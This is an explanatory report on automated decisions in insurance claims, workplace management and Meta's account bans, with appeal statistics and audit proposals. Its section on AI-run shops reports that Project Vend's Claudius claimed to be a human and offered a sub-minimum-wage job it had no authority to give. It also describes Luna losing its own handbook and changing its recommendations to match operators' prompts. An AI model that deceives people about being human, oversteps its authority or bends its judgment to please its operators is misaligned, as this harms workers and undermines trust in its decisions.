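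Cigna has said publicly that PxDx simply matches codes, and that it runs after treatment and so does not stop anyone from getting care. Hilton, in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, quotes the company as calling the suit "baseless" and saying that only a small subset of services go through PxDx. The code-matching defence has some merit, since one second might be enough to confirm that a code is missing from a list. But the software has already confirmed that, so a doctor who only repeats the check adds nothing. The plaintiffs say California law required Cigna to examine each claim individually.

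The case has narrowed since it began in July 2023. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge rejected some claims as too late. He also accepted that three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, lacked standing to claim that Cigna had used PxDx to refuse their treatment. Patients probably struggle to choose the right lawsuit when they can't see which process produced their refusal. Another plaintiff left under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated 12 August, so two remain. A second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 24 August, records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages and that the parties were still gathering evidence. It also mentions a separate class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

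If the accusations are true, both insurers would have had low override rates but needed different remedies. Hiring more doctors would have given Cigna's reviewers time to read the files. It would have done little for a naviHealth case manager who had already seen that her patient could not climb the stairs, because she would still have had to meet her target. Cigna's doctors would probably have missed errors planted in seeded cases, while naviHealth's case managers might have spotted them all if the test did not count towards their target.

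### What appeals reveal about the other refusals

Health insurers publish more about their appeals than most industries do. KFF, a health policy research group, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of those refusals, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of the refusals that were appealed.

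Multiplying the two rates shows that insurers reversed about 9.3 per cent of all refusals on appeal, or roughly 380,000, and upheld about 2.2 per cent. Nobody appealed against the other 88.5 per cent, about 3.6 million.

If every overturned refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right, the error rate across all refusals depends on those that were never appealed. It would be 9.3 per cent if they were all right and 97.8 per cent if they were all wrong. The overturn rate of 80.7 per cent falls within that range, but the range is too wide to show whether the true error rate is close to it.

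The same calculation can be done for three kinds of care after hospital with figures for June 2024 from the US health department's inspector general, who examined 19 insurers. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compiles these figures.

| Requests | Refusals appealed | Appeals overturned | Share of all refusals reversed | Share never tested | Bounds on the error rate |
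| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 88.5% | 9–98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% | 82% | 17–99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 69% | 13–82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% | 64% | 13–77% |

About 17 per cent of all nursing-facility refusals were reversed, compared with 13 per cent of those for long-term care hospitals. Among refusals that were appealed, the reversal rate was more than twice as high for nursing facilities. That larger gap may partly reflect weaker cases among the long-term care hospital appeals, since people appealed against those refusals twice as often.

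The figures for skilled nursing facilities are hard to defend. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that naviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14 per cent of them, while insurers that did the work themselves refused 11 per cent. Insurers overturned 97 per cent of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7 per cent of its own appealed refusals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Since almost every appeal succeeded, it is hard to believe that most of the patients who did not appeal would have lost.

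The insurers' trade association, AHIP, objects that the inspector general disregarded missing documents and other administrative reasons for refusals. If a hospital sends the key record only with the appeal, the first reviewer may have decided correctly from the file she had. KFF suggests that an insurer may also overturn a refusal without believing it was a mistake. When an insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the insurer's quality rating. Reversing the refusal may cost the insurer less, especially if few patients appeal.

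A refusal upheld on appeal can also be wrong. Dolores Millam, whose doctor had told her to keep weight off a broken leg for at least six weeks, lost two appeals after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her nursing home. A judge then ruled that her treatment should be paid for in full. The appeal figures therefore set bounds only on the assumption that appeals are decided correctly.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67 per cent of appealed refusals of standard requests in 2025. But insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can work out what share of all refusals they overturned.

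### Why people do not appeal

Some patients don't appeal because the refusal was right, or because they are content with the cheaper care they were offered. Others don't know how to appeal, and many are too ill. An appeal that goes beyond the first stages can take months. The chief operating officer of Calvary Hospital in New York, which treats dying patients, told STAT that "the appeal outlasts the beneficiary". During the appeal, the patient has to leave or pay. Millam's bill had reached almost $40,000 by the time she went home.

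Patients may also have little information with which to challenge a decision. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents patients, said she often found the nH Predict report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth says it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself.

Winning an appeal may not achieve much either. A former case manager told STAT that after a successful appeal, naviHealth would request new records and almost always issue another refusal within days. Gloria Bent won two appeals for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, and lost the third. NaviHealth said it issues repeat refusals for several reasons, including that an obstacle to going home has been removed, for example because someone has installed a ramp, or that it disagrees with the outside reviewer.

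Insurers can also influence who appeals. Lynch said a supervisor told her that she had too many appeals and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. The company said it asks in order to improve its service. In December 2022, according to the Senate report, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. Its stated aim was to make the correct decision early. An insurer could use such a model to find its mistakes and approve those requests at once, or to concentrate refusals on people it predicts will not appeal. Its appeal figures would improve either way.

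### Auditing the refusals nobody challenged

A random audit avoids this problem because patients don't choose whether they are in it. The HHS inspector general's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* reports one such audit, of 250 prior authorisation requests that 15 of the largest insurers refused during one week in June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the requests, and doctors read the medical records for some of them.

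The audit found that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, according to the American Hospital Association's *OIG Medicare Advantage coverage denials raise health care access concerns* (2022). Advisory Board (2022), a healthcare research firm, reports that the insurers had reversed only about 3 per cent of all refusals. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, about three-quarters of the wrongful refusals still stood.

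In the same year, patients appealed against 7.5 per cent of refusals and won more than eight in ten of those appeals. From appeals alone, the error rate could have been anywhere between about 6 and 99 per cent. The audit put it at 13 per cent, so the success rate of appeals is probably far higher than the share of all refusals that are wrong. Even at 13 per cent, insurers would have wrongly refused about 530,000 requests in 2024. The audit covered all kinds of care, so it can't show how often naviHealth was wrong about nursing homes.

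To narrow the bounds for 2024, an auditor would only need to sample refusals that nobody appealed against. If *a* is the share of those that turn out to be wrong, and if appeals were decided correctly, then:

Error rate = 9.3% + (88.5% × *a*)

Suppose independent doctors examine 400 randomly chosen unappealed refusals and find 40 wrong. The best estimate of *a*, the error rate among unappealed refusals, is then 10 per cent, which gives an overall error rate of about 18 per cent. Allowing for sampling error, the true overall rate would probably lie between 16 and 21 per cent, a range of about five percentage points instead of 88. At an hour per file, the review would take one doctor ten weeks.

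The auditors would need the hospital's records, and would sometimes need to talk to the patient's doctor, because if they saw only the insurer's file, they would uphold every refusal that resulted from a missing document. They should also read some approved requests without knowing which requests were approved and which were refused. Someone outside the insurer should choose the sample, for the same reason that companies do not choose which of their accounts an auditor checks.

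### Requiring a doctor to decide

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's history, individual circumstances and the recommendation of the doctor who requested the care. Any software an insurer uses must also draw on information about the individual patient, not solely on group data.

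SB 1120's rule on group data addresses a weakness of nH Predict, which bases its forecast on similar patients. But the law would probably not protect the patients in the Lokken case, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. Both insurers also already say that doctors make these decisions. SB 1120 requires the doctor to consider the case, which is hardly possible in 1.2 seconds, but it sets no minimum time and does not ban targets for agreeing with software. A regulator would still have to ask for the time logs and staff appraisals.

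Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The Medicare agency, CMS, told STAT that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending care. The inspector general's figures on nursing-facility admissions, from five months after the rules took effect, suggest that the rules had not fixed the first round of review, though the figures don't measure how often insurers ended stays early.

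### Medicare's own AI pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private contractors use AI to help review requests for selected services, including skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. A licensed clinician must review every refusal before the contractor issues it, according to *The WISeR Model*, a blog post by the hospital billing company Ensemble.

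The contractors receive a share of the savings. According to DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes this won't encourage refusals, because it will monitor the contractors and can cut their payments or remove them from the pilot. That safeguard works only if CMS discovers wrongful refusals, and it will miss most of them if it relies on appeals. In 2022 patients and providers appealed against only 6.4 per cent of prior authorisation refusals in traditional Medicare. CMS could avoid this by auditing a random sample of each contractor's refusals and basing the contractor's payments on the result.

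Early reports mostly concern delays. The *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office cites April 2026 figures from the University of Washington's medical system. Before the pilot, approval took one day for urgent requests and three days for standard ones. During the pilot, both took 15 to 20 days. These figures come from a single system, and hospitals have a financial interest in quick approvals, but making urgent requests wait as long as routine ones is a serious failure.

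The digital rights group EFF sued for records of the pilot and has published about 1,000 pages, including contracts, status reports and complaints from providers. EFF concludes that WISeR has caused widespread delays and refusals. But complaints can't show how common a problem is, and a June 2026 letter published by Representative DelBene's office (2026) said that CMS had still not released comprehensive data. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that a finding by the GAO, Congress's audit office, could lead to the pilot's repeal. If the pilot continues, CMS will need to publish waiting times as well as refusals, because overturn rates don't count patients who wait three weeks for an approval.

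## An AI shop manager that recommended dismissing a worker

NaviHealth's targets pushed staff towards the software's forecast. At a shop in San Francisco, people instead influenced the software by prompting an AI agent to reconsider an employee, and then reviewed its recommendation. The start-up Andon Labs, which set up the shop, announced on 14 August 2026 that the agent, called Luna, had decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

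Andon said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that "an AI boss has fired a human employee", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Whether it was depends on what counts as a boss. If the Dutch regulator is right, Uber's software was cutting off drivers with no person involved as early as 2018. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* makes a narrower claim, that this was the first known case of a large language model making such a decision. The title of Perrigo's TIME article, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), also attributes the firing to the model, Anthropic's Claude, which runs Luna. Both descriptions give the model a lot of credit, since people at Andon had a large part in the decision.

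### What Luna controls

Andon Market opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an AI manager called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Luna also advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes.

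Luna makes most of its decisions alone. *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post by Luna, says that no human approved that week's orders or changes to staff schedules beforehand. Luna refers problems such as a broken checkout tool to "the Board", apparently its operators at Andon. It also wrote the staff rules and judged workers by its own record of their conduct.

The workers' contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) reports that the company said at the launch, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." This promise of human review is odd because Andon's Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, says that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage".

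### From the handbook to the dismissal

Luna wrote the handbook six days before it hired the employee, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised a report by the technology publication The Decoder. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal.

Then the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory, as Andon put it. A language model works only from the text it is given, so an agent that runs for months has to store notes and retrieve them when they are relevant. If nothing prompts it to retrieve the handbook, the rules have no effect.

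The employee kept arriving late, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* says Luna answered late staff with "no worries" and granted days off even when the shop had to close. TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and did not comment on the other 11. That count comes from a single secondhand summary, so it needs some caution.

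There were other complaints besides lateness. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, recounts that Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. On another occasion, Luna told the employee to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

Andon's staff eventually stepped in and asked Luna to run "a deep memory search" for its guidelines, and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and proposed a warning. TechFeed says the warning would have been verbal, while Scottish Legal News calls it formal. An Andon researcher then told Luna that formal conversations, including a written warning, had already taken place. Luna reviewed the whole history and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the spending, the ignored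 instructions and general unreliability. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and decided to dismiss the worker. Luna had advised delivering the news in a conversation, so a human had to do it, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

### What was missing from the record

The missing entries on lateness worked in the employee's favour. The shop had been open for at most about 135 days when Andon announced the dismissal. That time fits within five 30-day periods, so at least one period must have included four or more of the 17 late arrivals. If those were unexcused, the employee had exceeded the handbook's limit of three. But six late arrivals could have been spread over the same time with no more than two in any 30 days, so someone with only Luna's formal entries might not have been able to show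 that even the first warning was due.

But the handbook counted only *unexcused* lateness, and it is hard to say what that meant when the manager replied "no worries". Luna may have meant only to be polite, but an employee who had read that message several times could reasonably think that the manager had excused the lateness, or at least that it did not put the job at risk. A reviewer would need the messages as well as the arrival times to decide how many of the 17 should count.

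The history of warnings is also unclear. The Next Web says that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. TechFeed cites an earlier Andon report in which Luna and Mona, a similar agent that runs a café in Stockholm, never issued a warning for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The two accounts may cover different periods, or Andon's own staff may have given the warnings. Who gave them matters because Luna changed its recommendation from another warning to dismissal on the basis of an existing written warning. Either Luna had issued that warning and lost track of it too, or a person had issued it and Luna, which was responsible for discipline, had never had the full file.

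Luna approved the snack purchase and then withdrew the approval, so the seriousness of this offence also depends on whether the employee had seen the second message before paying. Asking the employee would help settle this more than checking the timestamps would.

It is unknown whether anyone asked the employee to respond to the combined list of complaints. The accounts of the dismissal describe exchanges between Luna and its operators and don't mention such a request, though the earlier formal conversations may have given the employee a chance to explain the lateness. The employee might have had a good answer to some of the complaints, such as a clash with another job that a later start would have solved, or might have had none.

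Communication with Luna could be unreliable. When two doctors from a Boston hospital visited in June to buy mugs, Luna was offline, and it sometimes did not reply during the two weeks of emails that followed. Luna had also lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened. An employee's message about a delayed bus could also have been missed, although nobody has reported that this happened.

### Reviewers who shape the recommendation they review

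Andon's staff did fairly well on the four tests of meaningful review. They had the authority to keep the employee, plenty of time for a single case, and more information than Luna. They also understood the system better than almost any ordinary employer would. But they were not independent of the recommendation, because they had helped to produce it.

Andon filled gaps in Luna's information by telling Luna about the handbook and the earlier warnings, and a recommendation made without those facts would have been worse. But Andon also asked whether the employee was "really the right fit", which added no facts. A shop manager who hears that question from the owner can usually guess the expected answer, and language models are known for going along with the views of the person prompting them. Andon could have supplied the documents and asked only what the handbook required.

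The operators had set aside Luna's milder proposal and given it a reason to go further before it recommended dismissal. Their approval was therefore poor evidence that the recommendation was sound. It resembles the case of the second employee in Kraków who agrees with the first, except that here the same people prompted the recommendation and approved it. Barmann, who regards the shop largely as a marketing stunt, also thinks Luna seemed to be led to its decision.

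Andon says that its staff intervene only if Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, which cites TIME. Forgiving a late employee is neither illegal nor unethical, but staff intervened on this occasion because they thought Luna was managing badly. Any owner is entitled to do that, but it makes the dismissal much more their decision than the announcement suggested. Luna had also given them a choice between dismissal and a final warning, and they chose dismissal.

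Andon has a good answer to some of this. The attendance policy was clear, and the employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier", and a colleague told Pirate Wires that the employee had been unreliable. On the reported facts, dismissal looks defensible, and most shop owners would probably have dismissed the employee too.

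Still, a competent human boss would also have warned the employee earlier, after the third late arrival, when there was still time to improve. Luna's leniency may have kept the employee in the job longer but removed the clearest sign that the job was at risk. An employer that has tolerated something for months should normally give notice that it will no longer do so before dismissing anyone for it. If the written warning gave this notice and the employee kept arriving late afterwards, Andon's case is strong, but the published accounts don't give the date of the warning.

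A fairer process would have needed little. Someone at Andon who had not written the prompts could have read the full exchange, checked the 17 arrivals against the camera footage and the messages, and heard the employee's account before choosing between Luna's two options. Y Combinator lists a team of eight, so finding that person may have been awkward but not impossible.

In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs said its network of AI-run vending machines was small enough for staff to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand. Its staff presumably noticed through similarly close monitoring that Luna was ignoring its own policy. Staff at a chain with 500 AI-managed shops could not read every exchange. They might learn that a handbook had gone missing only after one manager had dismissed somebody under a rule that another had stopped applying.

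### The same case on seven models

After the dismissal, Andon replayed the case three times with each of seven AI models, according to TechFeed. It also replayed Luna's attempt to hire a replacement. The candidate had missed the first scheduled interview, and there were several other concerns about them.

| Replay | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Dismissal, seven models, three runs each | Four models recommended dismissal every time; GPT-5.6 Terra never did |
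| Dismissal, GPT-4o, added later | Dismissal in 20% of runs |
| Hiring the replacement | All 21 runs recommended hiring |
| Hiring, after a reminder of the dismissed worker's conduct | 18 of 21 runs wanted to check references first |
| Hiring, after a paid trial shift, with no referee reached | 17 of 21 runs recommended hiring |

Andon concludes that the most advanced models would have reached the same verdict as Luna, while weaker ones would have hesitated. GPT-4o fits that pattern. Andon tested this older OpenAI model because a user of the social network X had predicted that it would not dismiss anyone, and it had a reputation for agreeing with users too readily. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals remain unexplained.

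Three runs per model are too few to rank the models with much confidence. A model that recommended dismissal 40 per cent of the time would do so in all three runs about one time in 16, and a model that recommended it 60 per cent of the time would be equally likely never to do so. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that the dismissal was fair, because every replay starts from the same record. If the employee had a good explanation that nobody wrote down, all seven models would miss it.

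The hiring replays show more about how operators can steer the agent. One reminder from the operators, about a different person, changed 18 of 21 recommendations. The change was sensible but didn't last. Luna couldn't reach any of the candidate's referees, held a trial shift and again recommended hiring the candidate, who was turned down only because Andon then required at least one reference. An agent whose advice changes this much after a single reminder can't provide an independent check on its operators.

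Andon could test the dismissal in the same way by keeping the record fixed and changing the question. In separate runs, it could ask what the handbook required, whether the employee was the right fit, and whether there was a good reason to keep the employee on. Suppose a model recommended dismissal in 8 of 20 runs with the first question and 16 of 20 with the second. The wording would then account for half of the recommendations under the second question. Andon could also add an explanation from the employee to see whether a hearing changed the model's recommendation.

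Petersson is worried that models "are increasingly being trained to be more ruthless and follow goals", as he told Inc. in an interview that The Star reprinted. Luna was far from ruthless, but a future agent that applies a lateness rule promptly will give its operators less time to notice that the count is wrong.

### An AI supervisor with targets

Another possible remedy is to have a second AI agent supervise the first. Andon and Anthropic tried this in Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

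For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a better model, proper inventory tools and an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, which set its targets and decided on its requests to treat customers leniently. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred such requests but approved about eight times as many.

The approval rate alone can't show that the supervision was poor, since most of the requests might have been reasonable. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent under the new chief executive, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop gave up revenue on those as well. Anyone who judged the chief executive by discounts alone would have thought it was doing very well. Revenue improved in phase two and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, but Anthropic suggested that this may have happened in spite of the chief executive.

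Both agents ran on Claude, so they may have shared a tendency to please people. Luna and Mona showed a similar tendency when they approved all 26 leave requests they received. A supervisor running on another developer's model might do better, although there is evidence that different models increasingly make the same mistakes.

When someone reported that people were taking goods without paying, Claudius began seeking payment from the suspects. It also offered the person who reported it a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire a guard. The suspects could at least reply to a request for payment by saying they had already paid, but Claudius had begun to treat one person's report as proof of a debt. The Next Web notes that Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors.

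### Attendance points and leave that nobody entered

Large employers were counting late arrivals automatically long before a language model managed a shop. Under a policy that Walmart introduced in 2019, a worker generally gets one point for an unapproved absence and half a point for a late arrival, and can be dismissed after five points within six months. Amazon has deducted missed time from warehouse workers' balances of unpaid time off, and a worker whose balance falls below zero risks dismissal. Such a total is a decision metric, like a passenger's rating of an Uber driver, but it seems more objective because it comes from a clock.

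A time clock records that a worker was absent, but not why. In the United States, the Family and Medical Leave Act protects certain absences for illness and family care, and employers may not count them against a worker under a points system. A worker's points total is therefore lawful only if someone has entered any approved leave. In lawsuits over the systems at Walmart and Amazon, workers allege that approved leave was never entered in the attendance record and that they were penalised for days they were entitled to take. The attendance log alone could not settle these allegations, because the workers dispute its accuracy.

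In an invented example, a worker misses six days in six months, including two for hospital treatment that the company's leave department approved. Nobody passes the approval on to the attendance system, so it shows six points instead of four and flags the worker for dismissal. A manager who checks only the attendance file will see six absences against a limit of five and confirm the flag. The missing approval makes the worker look less reliable, unlike Luna's gaps, which made an employee look more punctual than the camera footage would have.

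As with the payment company's fraud flags, such errors can affect few people overall but a large share of those flagged. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 workers take enough approved leave to pass the limit if the system counts it. The approval is missing from the records of 10 of them, so the system wrongly flags them. It also correctly flags 19 of the other 950 workers, who pass the limit through unapproved absence. The errors affect only 1 per cent of the workforce, but they account for 10 of the 29 flags, or about 34 per cent. Workers who take the most leave, often because they or their relatives are ill, are the most exposed to these errors.

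The company could find most of these errors without judging the worker's character or fit. Before a dismissal, software could compare each absence with the leave department's approvals and hold the case if the two disagree. It could then send the worker a list of the dates, the points given for each and the name of someone who can remove them, with a few days to reply. A worker who is told only that the total has reached six may not realise that the treatment was counted, whereas one who sees "14 March, absent, one point" can answer with the approval letter for that day. Andon's employee could have used a similar list of the 17 late arrivals, with Luna's reply to each.

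## Meta's account bans and appeals decided by machine

In March 2026, Meta marked Camille Hanson's Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. She and her husband run a business from Portugal that teaches English to non-native speakers, and the accounts had nearly a million followers. Meta told her that she had broken its rules on fraud and deception, but it never told her which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*. Without that detail, the accusation was harder to answer.

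### Strikes and single violations

Meta can ban an account for many small violations or for one serious one, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Meta set up the Board to review its moderation decisions.

For most violations, Meta removes the post and may give the account a strike that expires after a year. The first strike usually brings a warning. Further strikes bring longer restrictions, and after a certain number Meta disables the account.

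Meta can ban an account over a single post if it considers the violation egregious, such as child sexual exploitation material or a serious threat of violence. The Oversight Board calls this "one and done". The approach makes sense where waiting would be dangerous, but the account holder gets no warning and can lose the whole account because of a single error. Many of the unexplained bans that users described to the Board appeared to be of this kind.

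Even a careful user would struggle to learn Meta's rules. One Meta page says that a 30-day restriction on posting can follow five strikes, and another says ten. On Instagram, Meta does not temporarily suspend accounts for breaking its rules. The only account restriction before a permanent ban is a block on live broadcasting, which many people never use.

Meta disables billions of accounts a year, according to Board member McConnell in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. Most are probably fake, so the total is a poor measure of how many real people lose their accounts.

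### What Meta gave to AI in March 2026

Meta had used AI to find spam and abuse for years. On 19 March, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced systems over the next few years, once each consistently outperformed its existing methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools build on large language models and will replace some of the work of outside moderators at firms such as Accenture. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that some months after the announcement, Meta laid off thousands of its own staff, including people who judged accounts and appeals.

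The announcement said people would keep "a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against account bans. This is weaker than promising that a person will read every appeal, because someone who designs the appeal software and checks a sample of its decisions could also be said to play a key role. In October, Ströbele Romero (2026, *Metas Willkür unterworfen*) asked Meta whether it guaranteed human review of appeals, but Meta did not answer.

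Meta also launched an AI assistant that usually replies within five seconds and can explain why Meta removed a post and how to appeal. It may help someone who has forgotten a password, but it did not help Jasmine Ault of Toronto, who lost her accounts in September and could reach only chatbots, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), citing CBC News, adds that Meta closed her appeal within minutes and did not allow another. She then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription that advertises better support, and reached another chatbot. Nobody outside Meta knows why it banned her, so the ban may have been correct.

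Reaching a person doesn't necessarily help either. Ann Austin, who runs an arts platform from Hamburg, took out the same subscription and spoke once to a Meta employee, who could do nothing for her.

### From the Hansons' notice to the final rejection

Hanson's notice said she could appeal, so she did. A week later Meta rejected the appeal. "All your information will be permanently deleted," it wrote, adding that she could not ask for another review.

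The published reports mention no opportunity to explain the business or send evidence. Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin who lost his accounts in May, told Ströbele Romero that he followed the appeal link and saw a message that Meta was checking his documents, although he had not submitted any. If the Hansons' appeal worked the same way, Meta decided it with the same information it had used for the ban.

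It is unclear whether a person took part in that second decision. The New York Times reported the case in *What Happened When Meta Used A.I. to Ban Accounts* (2026). A Chinese summary of that article, 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), says that users who appeal are again dealing with AI. The week's wait does not show that a person reviewed the appeal, since appeals can also sit in a queue for software.

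After the newspaper asked Meta about five banned accounts, Meta restored the Hansons' and apologised. It told them it had looked again and found that they had followed the fraud rules. Apparently Meta only had to look properly at what was already on the account, and needed no new evidence from them.

Meta said two of the five bans were mistakes and one was justified. Hackers had taken over the other two accounts and broken Meta's child-safety rules, so the company considered those bans correct as well. One of the hacked accounts belonged to Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Shortly before the ban, Meta had warned her of suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore, although she lives in Atlanta.

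By Meta's count, two of the five bans were mistakes. But the two hacked users had done nothing wrong either, so four of the five were false positives. Meta was right to lock a hijacked account quickly, but it could then have checked its own login warning and given the account back to Rodney. She sent in identity documents, complained to two consumer bodies and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, all without success. She also had to persuade sponsors that a 17-year-old organisation with a new 500-follower page was not an impostor.

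### The ban that the Oversight Board upheld

In June 2026 the Oversight Board decided its first case about a whole account. Users can't appeal bans to the Board, so Meta chose and referred the case.

The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and another used a sexual insult against her. She complained to Meta employees she knew, who had to raise the matter twice. The first time, Meta removed the insult. The second time, in 2025, it found the two bullseye threats and permanently banned the account. Meta had already restricted the account ten times, but only from broadcasting live.

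The Board upheld the ban because the threats were credible and severe, and had no value to public debate that could justify leaving them up. The account holder had also ignored repeated warnings. The account was close to the strike limit but had not reached it, so the ban depended on the threats.

The Board criticised the process for failing both the journalist and the account holder. A journalist without friends at Meta would have had no way to get help. If Meta had acted sooner, the account holder might have had more chances to change his behaviour. The Board also found that staff had no clear framework for deciding which safety risks were egregious, so two reviewers might reach different outcomes with the same information. Staff also could not impose a long suspension as a milder penalty.

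This ban was unusual because internal experts had examined the account after a personal complaint. The Board learned more about ordinary bans from over 750 public comments. Many people wrote that Meta had accused them of posting child exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it, and others wrote that it had refused their appeals within moments. People who feel wronged are more likely to write in, so the comments can't show how common these experiences are.

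Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations but set out principles for the whole industry. It said companies should tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played, let them argue their appeal in writing, and publish how many accounts they ban under each rule. The Board added that an appeal is not effective if companies "run the same decision through the same automated process".

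The Board wants companies to prioritise human review in "edge cases", above all for one-and-done violations, but it did not ask for a person to review every appeal. Something therefore has to identify the edge cases first. If software wrongly flags an English teacher with high confidence, her appeal will look routine.

Meta said it would respond in two months, according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026). Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it answers every Board recommendation publicly and has committed to implementing, or at least exploring whether it can implement, 80 per cent of them. That commitment does not cover principles that are not recommendations.

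### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

Meta denies that AI handles accounts worse than people do. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts said that the new tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations. These figures may well be correct, but the reported statement omits most of what an outsider would need to check them.

The main omission is the baseline error rate, without which a 13 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 20 per cent to 17.4 per cent or from 1 per cent to 0.87 per cent. It is also unclear whether Meta tested the tools on posts, account bans or appeals, how it chose the sample, and which human staff it compared them with. Roberts did not say who judged what counted as a mistake. If Meta's own reviewers did so under its rules, they would presumably have marked Rodney's ban as correct.

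Meta's earlier error figures, which cover content removals rather than account bans, depend heavily on how the error rate is defined. SmarterArticles quotes a Meta executive, Joel Kaplan, who wrote in January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. More recently, Meta put its wrongful removals over one quarter at under 0.1 per cent of all content on the two networks. These figures could both be true of the same quarter, because the lower one is a share of everything people post, most of which Meta never removes.

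Wrongful bans can increase even when there is a real improvement in the error rate. In the invented example below, human staff ban a million accounts, 10 per cent of them wrongly. A 13 per cent reduction in that error rate brings it to 8.7 per cent.

| Who decides | Accounts banned | Share wrong | Wrongful bans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human staff | 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| New AI, same number of bans | 1,000,000 | 8.7% | 87,000 |
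| New AI, catching 10% more real violations | 1,084,000 | 8.7% | 94,000 |
| New AI, 15% more bans | 1,150,000 | 8.7% | 100,000 |
| New AI, 50% more bans | 1,500,000 | 8.7% | 130,500 |

If Meta's two percentages described everything that had changed, wrongful bans would fall by about 6 per cent. They would rise if the number of bans grew by more than about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 1.15). Growth on that scale is plausible. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages, and that it can add capacity in any of them as needed.

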